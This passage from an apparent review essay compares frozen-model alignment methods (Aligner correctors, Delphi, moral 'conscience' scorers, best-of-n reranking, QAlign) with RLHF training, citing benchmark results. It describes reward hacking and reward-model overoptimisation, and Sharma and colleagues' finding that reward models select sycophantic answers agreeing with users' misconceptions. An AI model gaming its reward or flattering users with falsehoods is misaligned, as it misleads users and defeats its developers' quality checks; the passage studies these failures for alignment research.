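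Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, compared correctors with trained models. They gave three base models 313 requests for harmful content and scored the answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible). The last column shows the scores for each developer's own instruction-trained version, without a corrector.

| Model | Base model | Base model with Aligner | Trained version |
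|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.305 | 0.055 | 0.020 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.390 | 0.026 | 0.665 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.446 | 0.079 | 0.025 |

Aligner made all three base models much safer. The trained versions of Llama and Granite were even safer, but the trained Mistral was more harmful than its base model, presumably because its training made it more helpful without teaching it to refuse. An outside corrector like Aligner can therefore make a model nearly as safe as good safety training does, and much safer than training that neglects safety.

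Aligner also rewrote many answers that needed no correction. Azmat and colleagues tested it on answers to a set of requests, some of which sounded dangerous but were harmless. It substantially changed almost 90 percent of the harmful answers, but about half of all the answers it changed were harmless. Ethical-aligner, another corrector they tested, rewrote nearly every answer, and more than four fifths of the answers it changed were harmless. Aligner's changes to harmless answers didn't necessarily make them worse, since it is also meant to make answers more helpful.

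The researchers also had three reward models compare the rewritten answers with the originals. Aligner's rewrites won on 79 percent of TruthfulQA questions. Rewrites by the trained versions of Llama and Mistral won on 75 and 86 percent respectively, so a specialised corrector had no clear advantage over an ordinary trained model. The reward models agreed only moderately. The study also included no general tests of knowledge or reasoning, which could have shown whether rewriting introduces errors. Aligner took about 20 seconds to rewrite 16 answers on a powerful graphics processor, in addition to the time the base model took to write them.

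Other evaluators judge actions, such as Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and trained on 1.7 million human moral judgements. Delphi could take some context into account. For example, it labelled killing a bear as wrong, but killing a bear to save a child as acceptable. Human raters agreed with about 92 percent of its judgements. Delphi is separate from any generator, but its parameters encode the pooled views of many people, mostly American crowdworkers. Chang objects to this kind of averaging in RLHF.

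In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues used a moral scorer as an "artificial conscience" for agents playing 25 text adventure games. An agent estimates how many points each action will eventually bring, and a fixed amount is subtracted from the estimate if the scorer rates the action as immoral. The agents behaved less immorally and progressed about as far in the games. Pan, Chan and colleagues later built MACHIAVELLI (2023), a test based on 134 interactive stories, where a similar conscience also reduced harmful choices but the agents earned somewhat fewer points. Both results support separating moral judgement from the pursuit of a goal. But the agents' own parameters kept changing as they learned to play, so neither experiment tested whether a frozen model keeps its abilities.

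### Training and reranking with the same reward

To learn what freezing the parameters achieves, researchers have to optimise for the same reward with and without updating them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using the same setting as InstructGPT. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised answers for the smaller models' scores with either PPO or best-of-n.

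Under both methods, true quality rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in true quality well:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point to get the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the smaller reward model, true quality looked similar, though reinforcement learning did somewhat worse at first and reached a higher peak.

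This is the most direct evidence that a bad reward does damage even when the generator stays frozen. However, the experiment used an artificial stand-in for human judgement and didn't measure knowledge or reading. It also gives some support to Chang's concern about training, because reinforcement learning produced a larger KL divergence than reranking for the same reward, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that a larger divergence predicted more forgetting. Reranking can't cause forgetting at any divergence because it doesn't change the generator.

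The computation that reranking requires also limits how far it can exploit a reward model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach a divergence of about 10, and a service that samples 16 answers stays below 2. But these mistakes can matter even at ordinary sample sizes. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that on hard prompts, the chance of accepting a bad answer grows with the number of samples. If every answer the model writes is wrong and the reward model mistakes 2 percent of wrong answers for good ones, the chance of accepting one rises from 2 percent with a single sample to about 28 percent with 16.

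How serious this is depends partly on how success is measured. Earlier theoretical work found best-of-n suboptimal and vulnerable to reward hacking when the goal was the highest average true reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead judge methods by how often their answers win a comparison, and prove that the earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal on that measure.

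*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n reranking but can work worse than a less accurate one in RLHF. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are, so it learns slowly when the model's usual answers all get nearly the same score.

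Neither RLHF nor reranking is always better. Kirk and colleagues used the same reward model for RLHF with PPO and for picking the best of 16 answers from the SFT model. Reranking produced better summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, but RLHF did better on all three tests of following instructions. Reranking can only choose among answers the SFT model writes, which may be why it did worse on instructions, though the researchers did not investigate this.

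In the same study, reranking also avoided the slight loss of variety across posts that RLHF caused. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) likewise found no loss of vocabulary across prompts from picking the better of two answers, though using only two samples is a weak test. But for a single prompt, reranking narrows the range of answers by design, as the grandmother example shows. If the reward is pooled, a family that would prefer C almost never sees it.

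The best result for frozen models comes from Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*. Their method, QAlign, works towards the ideal RLHF policy separately for each prompt:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The program picks a random point in the answer, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. A reward model scores both versions. Apart from a correction for length, the program always accepts a version that scores at least as high, and accepts a worse one with probability exp((new score − old score)/β).
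4. After many repetitions, the program picks the most common final answer or, for open-ended questions, the one most similar to the others.

With β at 0.25, for example, the program accepts a version that scores half a point lower about 14 percent of the time, so it does not simply maximize the score. In the same experiments, best-of-n could get worse with more samples, while QAlign did not.

Faria and Smith applied QAlign to the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, using reward models trained on Tülu 3's preference data. Across two mathematics tests and tests of general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions, QAlign made fewer errors on average than the version trained with DPO. It also did better when the DPO version used the same amount of computation to write several answers and take a majority vote. This is good evidence that a system can use human preferences without changing the generator's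 parameters and still match or beat preference training on ordinary tests of ability. It doesn't show that DPO damaged the model. QAlign also has to repeat its search for every prompt.

A reward model can still select the wrong answer. In their 2023 study of sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree convincingly with users' misconceptions and sampled 4,096 answers to each. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 25 percent of the time with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, and about 75 percent of the time with the reward model used to train Claude 2. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the frozen model had written a truthful answer, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

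Although the test was deliberately difficult, reranking made the flattering model less sycophantic. But when the reward favours a pleasing error, the user can still receive that error even with frozen parameters. Freezing the parameters does preserve the model's ability to write the correct answer, so a developer who finds a better judge can use it without retraining the model.
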